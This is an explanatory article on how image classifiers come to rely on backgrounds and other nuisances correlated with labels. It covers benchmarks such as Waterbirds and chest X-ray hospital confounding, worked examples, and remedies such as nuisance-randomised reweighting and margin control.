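# Classifying images and detecting unfamiliar ones when the background is correlated with the label

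## Background: labels, nuisances and two meanings of "out of distribution"

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Engineers build one by training a neural network on many labelled pictures, adjusting its numerical settings until its answers match the labels. The pictures nearly always show more than the labelled object. If most of the ducks in a training set are on ponds, a network can label them correctly by recognising ponds. It will then do badly on a duck in a car park, and it may label a toy boat on a pond as a duck.

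Research on this problem usually uses the example of classifying pictures of birds. The label, y, is "waterbird" or "landbird", and the nuisance, z, is the background, water or land. A nuisance is a variable that affects the picture but is of no interest to the task, and whose relation to the label can change. The input, x, is the picture, which depends on both bird and background. When waterbirds mostly appear over water in the training data, label and background have a spurious correlation, meaning one that holds in those data but may not hold where people use the classifier. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem with cows and camels. A network trained on cows in green pasture and camels in desert can reach a low training error by separating green landscapes from beige ones, but it then fails on cows at the beach.

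The correlation strength ρ is the share of examples whose background is the one usually paired with their label. At ρ = 0.5, the background carries no information about the bird.

### Two tasks with one name

Data are "out of distribution" (OOD) when they come from a different distribution than the training data. The term is used for two tasks. In OOD generalisation, the classes are the same as in training, but their relation to the nuisance has changed. For example, more of the waterbirds now stand in forests, and the classifier should still label them as waterbirds. In OOD detection, the input belongs to none of the training classes. A boat is neither kind of bird, so either label would be wrong, and the system should flag the picture or pass it to a person.

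Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish covariate shift, which changes the inputs but not the set of classes, from semantic shift, which introduces new classes. When both occur, a model should detect the new classes and handle the changed inputs from known ones. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes. Its examples are a bicycle shown to a system with no such category (semantic shift) and night-time pictures of familiar categories (covariate shift). A more recent review, *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), draws the same distinction. However, which inputs a model should reject depends partly on its purpose. Yang and colleagues note that developers of high-risk applications such as medical imaging may want a model to refuse anything that departs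 from its training data, which would include images of a familiar disease from an unfamiliar scanner.

A changed background counts as covariate shift in the strict sense only when every picture determines its label. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in p(x), the distribution of pictures, while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the picture, stays the same. In a collection where the two kinds of bird are equally common, a photograph might be so blurred that only the water shows. The bird is then a waterbird with probability 0.95 if ρ is 0.95, but with probability 0.5 if ρ is 0.5. Changing ρ therefore changes p(y|x) for the same pixels, and a network that had learned the training probabilities perfectly would give wrong ones on the new data.

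For detection, Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define an input as semantically OOD if its label does not occur in training. If such an input's nuisance value does occur in training, it is a shared-nuisance OOD input, such as a boat on water. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, had already made this distinction, calling such inputs "spurious OOD" and using an indoor cat as the contrasting case.

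| Picture | Label in training? | Background in training? | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull over the sea | Yes | Yes, the usual pairing | "Waterbird" |
| Gull in a forest | Yes | Yes, a rare pairing | "Waterbird" |
| Boat on water | No | Yes | Flag it |
| Cat indoors | No | No | Flag it |

The boat is harder to detect than the cat, and cases like the boat are probably more common in practice. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, a factory wants to find defective products on its own floor, where defective and sound products pass under the same lights.

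The two tasks are linked because many detectors compute their score from the same classifier that labels the images. In Ming and colleagues' bird experiment, the classifier labelled 93.9% of the unfamiliar water scenes as waterbirds. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, from 2025, still describes existing detectors as often vulnerable to spurious correlations.

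### Terms from training and information theory

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function ℓ puts a number on how bad each prediction is, and training looks for the network settings θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

θ_ERM = argmin_θ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The formula does not distinguish a bird's beak from the lake behind it. When 95% of the pictures follow the pattern, the rule "water means waterbird" is right for 95% of them, and the exceptions add little to the average. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* explains that ERM is normally expected to work on new data because that data is assumed to come from the same distribution as the training data.

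A network computes its answer in layers. The second-to-last layer outputs a list of numbers called the penultimate representation, r(x), and the final layer turns that list into one score per class. In ResNet-18, a common image network, the list has 512 numbers. One of them might rise with the length of a bird's beak and another with the amount of blue in the picture.

Two variables are independent if knowing one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged, so that p(y, z) = p(y)p(z). Bird and background are independent when waterbirds make up the same share of the land pictures as of the water pictures. They are conditionally independent given the representation r(x) if, once r(x) is known, the background adds nothing about the bird. Neither property implies the other. For example, let y and z be two fair coin tosses, and let r(x) show only whether they match. The tosses are independent,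 but they are not independent given r(x), because r(x) and z together determine y. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) requires conditional independence in its method, nuisance-randomised distillation (NuRD), because features can mix label and nuisance in this way.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a predicted distribution q lies from the true one p:

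KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The KL divergence between two probability distributions is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. If a network gives "waterbird" a probability of 95% when the true probability is 50%, the divergence is 1.20 bits. Swapping the two probabilities changes it to 0.71 bits, so the order matters. Puli and colleagues score a classifier by the negative of its average KL divergence from the true label probabilities on the test distribution, so the best possible score is zero.

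Mutual information, I(y; z), is the KL divergence between the joint distribution p(y, z) and the product p(y)p(z). It is zero exactly when y and z are independent. With two equally common types of bird, identifying the label takes one bit of information. The background provides 0.71 bits of that information at ρ = 0.95, 0.53 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.12 at ρ = 0.7.

### How the test sets are made

Four image tasks recur in the work on NuRD and on shared-nuisance detection. The same task name can refer to different versions in different papers, so scores from different papers often cannot be compared.

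Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They used the outlines supplied with the Caltech-UCSD Birds photographs to cut out each bird and paste it onto a scene from the Places collection. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo or broadleaf forests. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the validation and test sets, each class splits evenly between the backgrounds. An ERM network trained to convergence reached 97.3% average test accuracy but only 60.0% on its worst group, the least accurate of the four combinations of bird type and background.

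The even validation set makes tuning a classifier easier, because it shows how well the classifier does on the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a typical project would not have one. Puli and colleagues rebuilt the task without it, using equal numbers of the two birds, with 90% on their usual background in training and 10% in the test set. For detection, Ming and colleagues and Zhang and Ranganath use scenes with no bird as the unfamiliar inputs, so the boat is more an illustration than a description of the test.

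Coloured-MNIST is built from MNIST, a dataset of grey handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave digits 0–4 one label and digits 5–9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a classifier that recognised every digit would score only 75%. They coloured each digit red or green to match its final label, then reversed some of the colours. They did this at a different rate in each environment, meaning a set of data with its own relationship between nuisance and label. The probability of reversal was 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in training, but usually indicates the wrong label in the test environment. An ERM network scored 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment. Puli and colleagues use only the digits 0 and 1, with a single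 training environment in which colour and label agree 90% of the time. Zhang and Ranganath also train on 0s and 1s, and use the other digits in the same two colours as unfamiliar inputs.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with recorded attributes. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the nuisance is gender. The correlation between them occurs naturally in the photographs. Of the 162,770 training images in the version used by Sagawa and colleagues, 1,387 show blond men, and researchers cannot create more images of this rare combination as they can for Waterbirds. Bald people serve as the unfamiliar inputs because they have no hair colour. Ming and colleagues train on grey against non-grey hair instead of blond against dark, which is one reason their CelebA results differ from those of Zhang and Ranganath.

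For the X-ray task, Puli and colleagues pooled two collections of chest images, MIMIC and CheXpert. In training, 90% of the pneumonia images come from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert, and the test set reverses this. Pneumonia and healthy cases are equally common in both the training and test sets. There are 12,446 training images and 400 test images, each shrunk to 32×32 pixels, which is far too coarse for clinical reading. The nuisance is harder to locate than a lake, because the scanner affects the whole image, including the lungs.

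### Pneumonia classifiers that recognised the hospital

The X-ray task imitates a failure already seen in real hospital data. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. They trained a standard network, DenseNet-121, on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana images as an outside test for pneumonia. The rate of pneumonia was 34.2% in the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% in the NIH images and 1.0% in the Indiana images.

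They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random pneumonia image above a random image without pneumonia; 0.5 is chance. The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from those sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, about the same as networks trained and tested on one source (0.802 and 0.750). Most of the apparent gain from more data must therefore have come from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861.

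A network trained to identify the source hospital was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Part of the signal came from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have hidden the source, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

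To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues drew five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They held the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied the rate at each hospital. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test images and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled images and 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. A stronger link between hospital and disease thus raised the network's score on images from the hospitals it was trained on and lowered its score in Indiana.

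Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise, and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. The widening gap between inside and outside scores is better established than the fall in the outside score. Labelling also makes the hospitals harder to compare. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive even when the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which accounts for some of that 34.2%.

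Training and testing within a single hospital would not have removed the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with their colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they later inspected the images by hand.

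## Why a classifier fails when the background changes sides

The hospitals that Zech and colleagues compared differed in several ways at once, including their scanners, their patients and their labelling. To study one cause alone, Puli and colleagues define a nuisance-varying family: a set of distributions that differ only in how the nuisance depends on the label. Each member D of the family has the form

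p_D(y, z, x) = p(y) p_D(z | y) p(x | y, z)

The formula describes generating a picture in three steps, drawing first a label, such as waterbird, then a background given that label, then a picture given both. Only the middle factor has the subscript D, so only the pairing of birds with backgrounds can change. The share of waterbirds, p(y), and the distribution of pictures for a given bird and background, p(x | y, z), stay fixed. A test set in which most waterbirds stand on land therefore belongs to the same family as the usual training set, but data from a new camera that made the same scenes look different would not. The definition also gives every background some chance of appearing with every label, so the correlation can be strong but never total.

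The probability of a label given the picture follows from Bayes' rule:

p_D(y | x) ∝ p(y) Σ_z p_D(z | y) p(x | y, z)

Because the sum includes the factor that changes, p_D(y | x) changes with the pairing of background and label, as it did for the blurred photograph, unless the image alone determines the label.

### Coloured digits, worked by hand

In Puli and colleagues' version of Coloured-MNIST, the digit matches the label 75% of the time and the colour matches it 90% of the time. The two labels are equally common, and digit and colour mismatch the label independently of each other. The digit therefore gives odds of 3 to 1 for its label, and the colour gives odds of 9 to 1.

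When digit and colour point to the same label, the odds multiply to 27 to 1, a probability of 0.96. When they disagree, they partly cancel:

P(colour's label | disagreement) = (0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.75

The best predictor for the training data therefore always follows the colour, even when the digit indicates a different label, and is right 90% of the time. In the test set, the same rule is right only 10% of the time, because that is how often colour matches the label. The ERM network of Puli and colleagues scored 90% and 10% on the two sets. A classifier that used only the digit would have scored 75% on both.

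The overconfidence also shows in the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. On the test set, the colour-following predictor has an average log loss of 1.70 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). A predictor that ignores the picture and gives each label a probability of one half has a log loss of only 0.69 nats.

The best predictor switches abruptly from digit to colour. If colour matched the label 70% of the time in training, the best predictor would follow the digit whenever the two disagreed, and its accuracy would stay at 75% when the colours were flipped. Once colour matches the label more than 75% of the time in training, the best predictor follows colour instead, and its test accuracy falls sharply.

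### A Gaussian example

The other example from Puli and colleagues replaces classes with numbers, and each input mixes label and nuisance. Writing N(m, v) for a bell curve with mean m and variance v, they set

y ~ N(0, 1), z ~ N(ay, 0.5), x₁ ~ N(y − z, 1.5), x₂ ~ N(y + z, 0.5)

The number a picks the member of the family. Training uses a = 1 and testing uses a = −1. If e is the noise in z, and n₁ and n₂ are the noise added to the two inputs, then

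- in training, x₁ = −e + n₁ and x₂ = 2y + e + n₂;
- in testing, x₁ = 2y − e + n₁ and x₂ = e + n₂.

The label was in x₂ during training and is now in x₁. The best predictor for the training data estimates y as (4x₁ + 16x₂)/39, with a variance of 7/39, or about 0.18. It puts most of its weight on x₂. The small weight on x₁ helps because x₁ contains −e, which cancels part of the noise in x₂.

On the test data, the average squared error of this predictor is 1185/1521, or about 0.78, more than four times the variance it claims. Compare it with a predictor that ignores the input and always answers N(0, 1). The difference in average log loss is

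½ ln(7/39) + 0.78/(2 × 0.18) − ½ ≈ 0.81 nats

in favour of ignoring the input. Puli and colleagues calculate a difference of about 1.6 nats, because they treat the noise in x₁ and x₂ as independent, although both contain e. Their conclusion survives the correction, but the failure is half as large and of a different kind. Ignoring the input gives a squared error of 1, so the trained predictor's estimates are still better than nothing. It loses because it is overconfident. With an honest variance of 0.78 it would win by 0.12 nats. The estimates themselves become worse than ignoring the input only when a falls below about −1.4 or rises above about 4.6.

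The sum x₁ + x₂ does not contain z, and its relation to y is the same for every a, so it is an uncorrelating representation.

### When the bird alone settles the label

In both examples, the nuisance adds information that the rest of the input lacks, so using it lowers the loss on data like the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind for linear regression, where relying on the spurious feature can improve performance as long as the distribution stays the same.

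This explanation does not cover Waterbirds, where the bird's body determines the label, so a network could reach zero error without using the background. ERM networks use the background anyway. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute this to how training selects among rules that all fit the training data.

Their demonstration uses a label y of +1 or −1 and an input of 300 numbers:

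x = [10z, y, δ]

The nuisance z equals y in 90% of training examples and −y in the rest. The second number in each input is the label y, and δ stands for 298 numbers of noise. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and predicts the sign of the total, so it would classify every example correctly if it put a positive weight on y and ignored the other numbers. Puli and colleagues trained one on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where z equals y only 10% of the time. It labelled every training example correctly, but its test accuracy was below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training data. It scored about 90% on test examples where z equalled y and about 30% on those where z equalled −y.

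The explanation depends on the margin, which is the classifier's output multiplied by the true label. A positive margin means a correct answer, and a larger one means a more confident answer. The log loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), keeps falling as the margin grows, so training keeps enlarging the weights even after every answer is right. Earlier work had shown that the weights of a linear classifier then approach the direction of the max-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

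The classifier therefore learns the rule that needs the smallest weights. Suppose there are 100,000 training examples, 10,000 noise features and only ten exceptions to the pattern. A rule that uses y alone needs a weight of 1. The nuisance feature is ten times as large, so a weight of about 0.14 on it is enough for every example except the ten. Each exception has its own random pattern of noise, so tiny weights matched to those ten patterns can push the exceptions to the right side. These weights hardly affect the other examples, because unrelated random patterns nearly cancel. The squared weights of this combined rule add up to about 0.025, against 1 for the rule that uses y, so the classifier learns the background and memorises the exceptions.

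Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the nuisance than on y when few training examples break the correlation, there are many noise features relative to the number of those examples, and the nuisance is large enough in the input. This can happen even when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so we can't use it to predict how strong the correlation can be before a particular image network fails.

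Their remedy is to change the loss so that training pushes all margins towards the same value. A classifier that relies on the background has large margins on ordinary examples and small ones on exceptions, and the new loss penalises that difference. In the linear example, if there are more training examples than features, the only rule with equal margins is the one that uses y alone. They call the approach margin control (MARG-CTRL) and test four versions:

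- σ-damp shrinks the margin before it enters the log loss, by a factor that falls as the margin grows. With a temperature setting T, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.28T.
- σ-stitch is the ordinary log loss up to a chosen margin, beyond which the loss rises again.
- Marg-log adds the penalty λ log(1 + f(x)²), where f(x) is the classifier's output and λ sets the strength.
- Spectral decoupling, which other researchers had proposed for different reasons, adds λ f(x)².

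The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast first train an ordinary network, use it to guess which examples are exceptions, and then train again. "Groups known" means the validation data record the nuisance, so the researchers could choose settings by worst-group accuracy. "Groups unknown" means they had only the labels.

| Method | CelebA, groups known | CelebA, groups unknown | Waterbirds, groups known | Waterbirds, groups unknown |
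|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8 | 57.5 | 70.8 | 69.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 | 53.3 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 | 67.8 | 68.0 | 60.0 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 | 70.8 | 78.6 | 74.8 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 74.5 |
| Marg-log | 82.8 | 74.2 | 78.2 | 77.9 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 | 70.3 | 80.5 | 78.7 |

All four versions beat ERM in every column, and their advantage over the two-stage methods is clearest when the groups are unknown. But each figure averages only two training runs, and the ERM baseline is unstable. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay, which keeps weights small. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both limit the margins, so well-tuned ERM works partly like their method. In the best ERM run, the loss curves for ordinary examples and exceptions were similar, which fits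 this explanation.

Margin control suits tasks in which something in the picture fully determines the label. It does not help in this way on Coloured-MNIST, where colour improves prediction on the training data.

### Larger models and memorised exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, had already described networks that memorise exceptions, but connected this to model size. A model is overparameterised when it is large enough to fit every training example. They trained models of increasing size with reweighting, which makes each rare example count for more in the loss. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every size.

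On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Networks large enough to fit all the training data had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the researchers fed features from a fixed ResNet-18 into simpler classifiers. The best one used 90 random combinations of the features and had a worst-group error of 26.6%. No classifier that fitted the training set perfectly had a worst-group error below 42.4%.

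When the exceptions carry a high weight, a small model has to find a rule that covers them because it cannot memorise them. A large model can fit all the pictures in many ways, and Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the way that needs the least memorising. If the background predicts the label correctly in 95% of the pictures, the model has to memorise only the other 5%. A rule based on the bird might require more memorising, because some birds are hard to recognise.

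The researchers tested this in a simulation with 3,000 examples. The nuisance matched the label in 90% of them and could be read almost perfectly from its features, much as in Coloured-MNIST. The features that reflected the label were much noisier and would alone allow at most about 84% accuracy. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while that of large models levelled off at around 55%. When the researchers removed the information about the nuisance, or made the groups equal in size, larger models did better on the worst group instead.

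The two accounts agree that a classifier can combine a simple rule with memorised exceptions, but they disagree about what this requires. In this simulation, the label features are noisy, so the background helps predict the label, and the result depends on the model's size. The 2023 demonstration shows the same behaviour when the label can be read directly and the classifier has only 300 weights for 1,000 examples. Shrinking a model therefore does not guarantee that it will stop relying on the background.

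### Correlations created by pooling data

Merging two datasets can create a spurious correlation that neither has alone, as happened when Zech and colleagues pooled data from hospitals with different rates of pneumonia.

*When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies this with four public collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest. The rate of pneumonia is 6.82% in MIMIC's 243,000 images and 1.31% in NIH's 113,000. When the two are combined, MIMIC supplies about 92% of the images with pneumonia but only 67% of those without. The rate of oedema, a build-up of fluid, varies even more, from 1.23% in PadChest to 26.01% in CheXpert.

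For each of nine labels, researchers trained one DenseNet-121 on images from one hospital and another on the same images plus those from a second hospital. They tested both networks on images from both hospitals, which favoured the network trained on both. Even so, adding the second hospital's images lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%). When the researchers held the total number of training images constant, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons.

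In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for images that a guess based on the hospital would get right and fell for those it would get wrong, as expected if the network uses the hospital as a clue. Compton and colleagues then discarded disease-free images from one hospital until both had the same disease rate. Worst-group accuracy improved in 45 of the 47 cases, which also suggests that the network was using the hospital. Training on the balanced pool beat training on the single hospital in only 33 of those 45 cases, perhaps because of the discarded data.

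Adding data from another hospital nearly always helped with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but often hurt with pneumonia. Pneumonia is harder to see, which may make the hospital a more useful clue. For most diseases, results were also worse when the added hospital had a lower rate of disease than the original one. All the networks compared here misclassified most of the images in their worst group, with a median worst-group accuracy of 0.36 for cardiomegaly and 0.16 for pneumonia.

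Networks can easily detect which hospital an image came from. A linear classifier could identify an image's source almost perfectly from the internal representation of any of these disease classifiers, even for hospitals absent from the disease classifier's training data. A network trained to recognise the source distinguished MIMIC and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images with 99.6% accuracy, using only an 8×8-pixel square from the centre of each image.

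### Background reliance in pretrained classifiers

Most of the networks above learned from thousands of images, or a few hundred thousand. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that current vision models still use the background, even though they first train on millions of images or more, often with captions, and may have seen many ducks away from ponds. How much they use it depends heavily on the object.

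Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and filled the holes to leave plausible empty scenes. Six representative models named the missing object correctly in 13.3% of these scenes, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The researchers then pasted objects into different scenes to make about 950,000 new combinations, and tested 35 models on them, including CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions. Every model became less accurate as the background became less related to the object, losing 9 to 19 percentage points between the most and least related scenes. The average loss was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after adjusting for the object's size and position and for the difficulty of particular cut-outs and scenes.

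Bersch and colleagues measured how closely related two classes are by how similar their representations are in trained classifiers. Distances based on word meanings gave different curves. For some backgrounds, mostly of places that people build or use, accuracy even rose as the mismatch grew.

They also examined the vision transformer, a type of model that processes an image in small patches and combines them to produce its answer. In some errors, many patches supported the right object, but the model chose another class after combining them. Most of the additional errors at greater distances were simpler, with little sign of the object in any patch.

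A few pairings of object and background can account for much of the lost accuracy. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with accuracy on the same objects against plain grey, averaged over 20 ImageNet classifiers.

| Object | Clouds | Sky | Grass | Sea | Building |
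|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | −4.2 | −5.5 | −44.1 | −36.5 | −51.3 |
| Truck | −1.3 | −0.5 | −18.9 | −21.4 | −6.5 |
| Dog | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −2.1 |

Li used these classifiers to find the assignment of backgrounds to objects that lowered accuracy most, then tested it on other classifiers and new photographs. The other classifiers' mean accuracy was 43.7% with this assignment, compared with 50.3% with random ones. Aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea caused most of the difference. The classifiers thus share the weakness, which suggests that it comes largely from their training photographs. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found something similar within the CLIP family. On 33,000 images with varied backgrounds, mostly the same classes lost accuracy in every version of the model.

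Pasting an object onto a new background can itself cause errors, and some reported accuracy drops include those errors. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) trained three image encoders on about 92 million captioned images, two of them with the contrastive methods behind CLIP and its successor SigLIP. A simple classifier on top of each encoder then sorted images into nine broad classes. For the two contrastive encoders, accuracy fell from about 96% on the original photographs to 77–78% when the objects were placed on backgrounds from random classes, a drop of 18 to 19 points. Accuracy fell by about 7 points even when the background came from another image of the same class, so the mismatch between object and background accounts for only 11 or 12 points of the drop. The third encoder, trained without the contrastive comparison, had a slightly smaller total drop of 17 points.

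Other nuisances can reduce accuracy more than the background does. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested an older CLIP model on fruit and vegetables in unusual colours, such as a yellow aubergine, and the model's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 51.3%. The classifier's design also matters. A diffusion classifier uses an image generator to reconstruct the picture under each possible label, then picks the label with the lowest total error. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) points out that a large background contributes most of the pixels to that total, whatever the object is.

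Background context misleads some chat models that accept images and helps others. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) compared object recognition in full scenes and with the background masked. Masking the background raised accuracy from 62% to 71% for LLaVA, an open model, but lowered it from 91% to 76% for InternVL, another open model.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 124 kinds of misleading visual clue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day, and generated ten new images for each. The best of 15 chat models, o4-mini, correctly answered 51% of the multiple-choice questions about these images, compared with 82% of ordinary questions. Random guessing would score 41%. The gap overstates how often such errors occur in normal use, because the researchers started from questions that GPT-4o got wrong and kept only clues that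 clearly misled at least one of three leading models. Backgrounds were only one of six categories of clue, and the 15 models are now several generations old. Warning GPT-4o in the prompt about misleading features raised its accuracy on the generated images from 43% to 58%, still about 20 points below its score on ordinary questions.

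## Specifying the nuisance and breaking its link with the label

To train a classifier that doesn't rely on the background, developers have to supply some knowledge beyond the images and labels. Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) prove this with a small example in *Nuisances via Negativa*. The input is two signs, x₁ and x₂, each of which matches the label (+1 or −1) 90% of the time in training. In one family of distributions x₁ is the stable feature and x₂ is the nuisance, while in another family the roles are reversed. The training data look identical in both cases. Of the 16 possible rules for predicting a label from two signs, only "answer x₁" beats guessing on every member of the first family. But that rule is always wrong on a member of the second family in which x₁ always disagrees with the label. So no algorithm can use these data to learn a rule that is safe in both families.

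The missing knowledge can come from a record of the nuisance, a part of the picture that shows the nuisance without the object, or a version of the picture in which the object is unrecognisable.

### Weights from recorded metadata

Sometimes a dataset records the nuisance, such as the scene behind each bird or the hospital that took each X-ray. NuRD's first step, nuisance randomisation, then gives each example a weight that makes the data behave as if label and nuisance were independent. The target is the nuisance-randomised distribution:

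p⊥(x, y, z) = p(y) p_tr(z) p(x | y, z)

Here p_tr is the training distribution. The target has the same mix of birds and the same mix of backgrounds as the training data, and a given bird on a given background looks the same, but bird and background are drawn separately. The training distribution itself is

p_tr(x, y, z) = p_tr(z) p_tr(y | z) p(x | y, z)

Dividing the target by the training distribution gives the weight:

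w = p(y) / p_tr(y | z)

Take 1,000 pictures, half of them waterbirds, with ρ = 0.9.

| Bird | Background | Images | Probability of this bird given the background | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | Water | 450 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Waterbird | Land | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 250 |
| Landbird | Land | 450 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Landbird | Water | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 250 |

The four groups now count equally, so the rule "water means waterbird" is right for only half of the total weight. If the classifier will face a different but known mix of labels, Puli and colleagues multiply the training weights by p_te(y)/p_tr(y), the ratio of each label's frequency in use to its frequency in training.

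Weighting makes the data noisier, because the 100 exceptions carry half of the loss. A standard measure of this cost is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.309 + 100 × 25) = 360

For n images, the formula simplifies to 4ρ(1 − ρ)n. With 1,000 images, the effective sample size is 190 at ρ = 0.95 and about 40 at ρ = 0.99, where ten exceptions account for half of the loss.

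With so few exceptions, smaller weights can work better. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, show this for a linear regression on two groups that differ only in their baseline, a₀ or a₁. If the smaller group makes up a share p_tr of the training data and p_te of the test data, the best share of the total weight to give it is approximately

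p* = (p_te + η p_tr) / (1 + η), where η = σ²(d + 1) / [n (a₁ − a₀)² p_tr(1 − p_tr)]

Here d is the number of features and σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, with 10% in the smaller group, the test set is balanced, and σ² and the difference in baseline are both 1. The formula gives the smaller group 42% of the weight with 20 features and 29% with 100, instead of the 50% that would match the test set. The best share approaches 50% as the number of examples grows.

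Holstege and colleagues also tune the weights on held-out data. This improved several existing methods, with the largest gains when the training set or its smallest groups were small. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) adjusts the weight of each image directly. The best weights raised the rare groups but left the groups unequal.

Reweighting cannot add a combination of label and nuisance that is missing from the training set, such as waterbirds on land. The definition of a nuisance-varying family rules this case out, but in practice the training set also needs more than a handful of examples of each combination.

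Metadata can also be too coarse. Recording only the hospital would not have separated the two departments at Mount Sinai, which used different scanners.

### Image borders and the weight model

When nobody has recorded the background, part of the image can substitute for it. For Waterbirds, Puli and colleagues use a 14-pixel border, which contains 23% of the pixels in each 224×224 image. For the 32×32 X-rays, they use a 4-pixel border, which contains 44% of the pixels and lies outside the lungs. NuRD needs the border only during training, and the classifier always receives the whole image.

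Cropping off the border doesn't solve the problem, because the background continues into the centre. ERM networks trained on cropped images scored 65% on the Waterbirds test set and 39% on the X-rays, compared with 66% and 37% for those trained on whole images.

A bird picture's border has 11,760 pixels, and no two pictures have the same border. Developers therefore cannot find p(y | z) by counting, as they can when z is one of two backgrounds or two hospitals. Instead, they train a network, called the weight model, to predict the label from the border alone.

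The weight model must not memorise its training images. If it did, it would give the true label of each one a probability of 1, and every weight would equal p(y). With equally common labels, all the weights would be 0.5, and weighted training would be the same as ERM. Puli and colleagues prevent this by cross-fitting:

1. Split the training data into K equal parts, called folds. They use five.
2. For each fold, train a weight model on the other K − 1 folds.
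3. Use that model to compute the weights for the fold it has not seen.
4. Rescale the weights so that each label keeps its original share of the data.

The classifier's training then multiplies each image's loss by its weight, or draws images at random in proportion to their weights.

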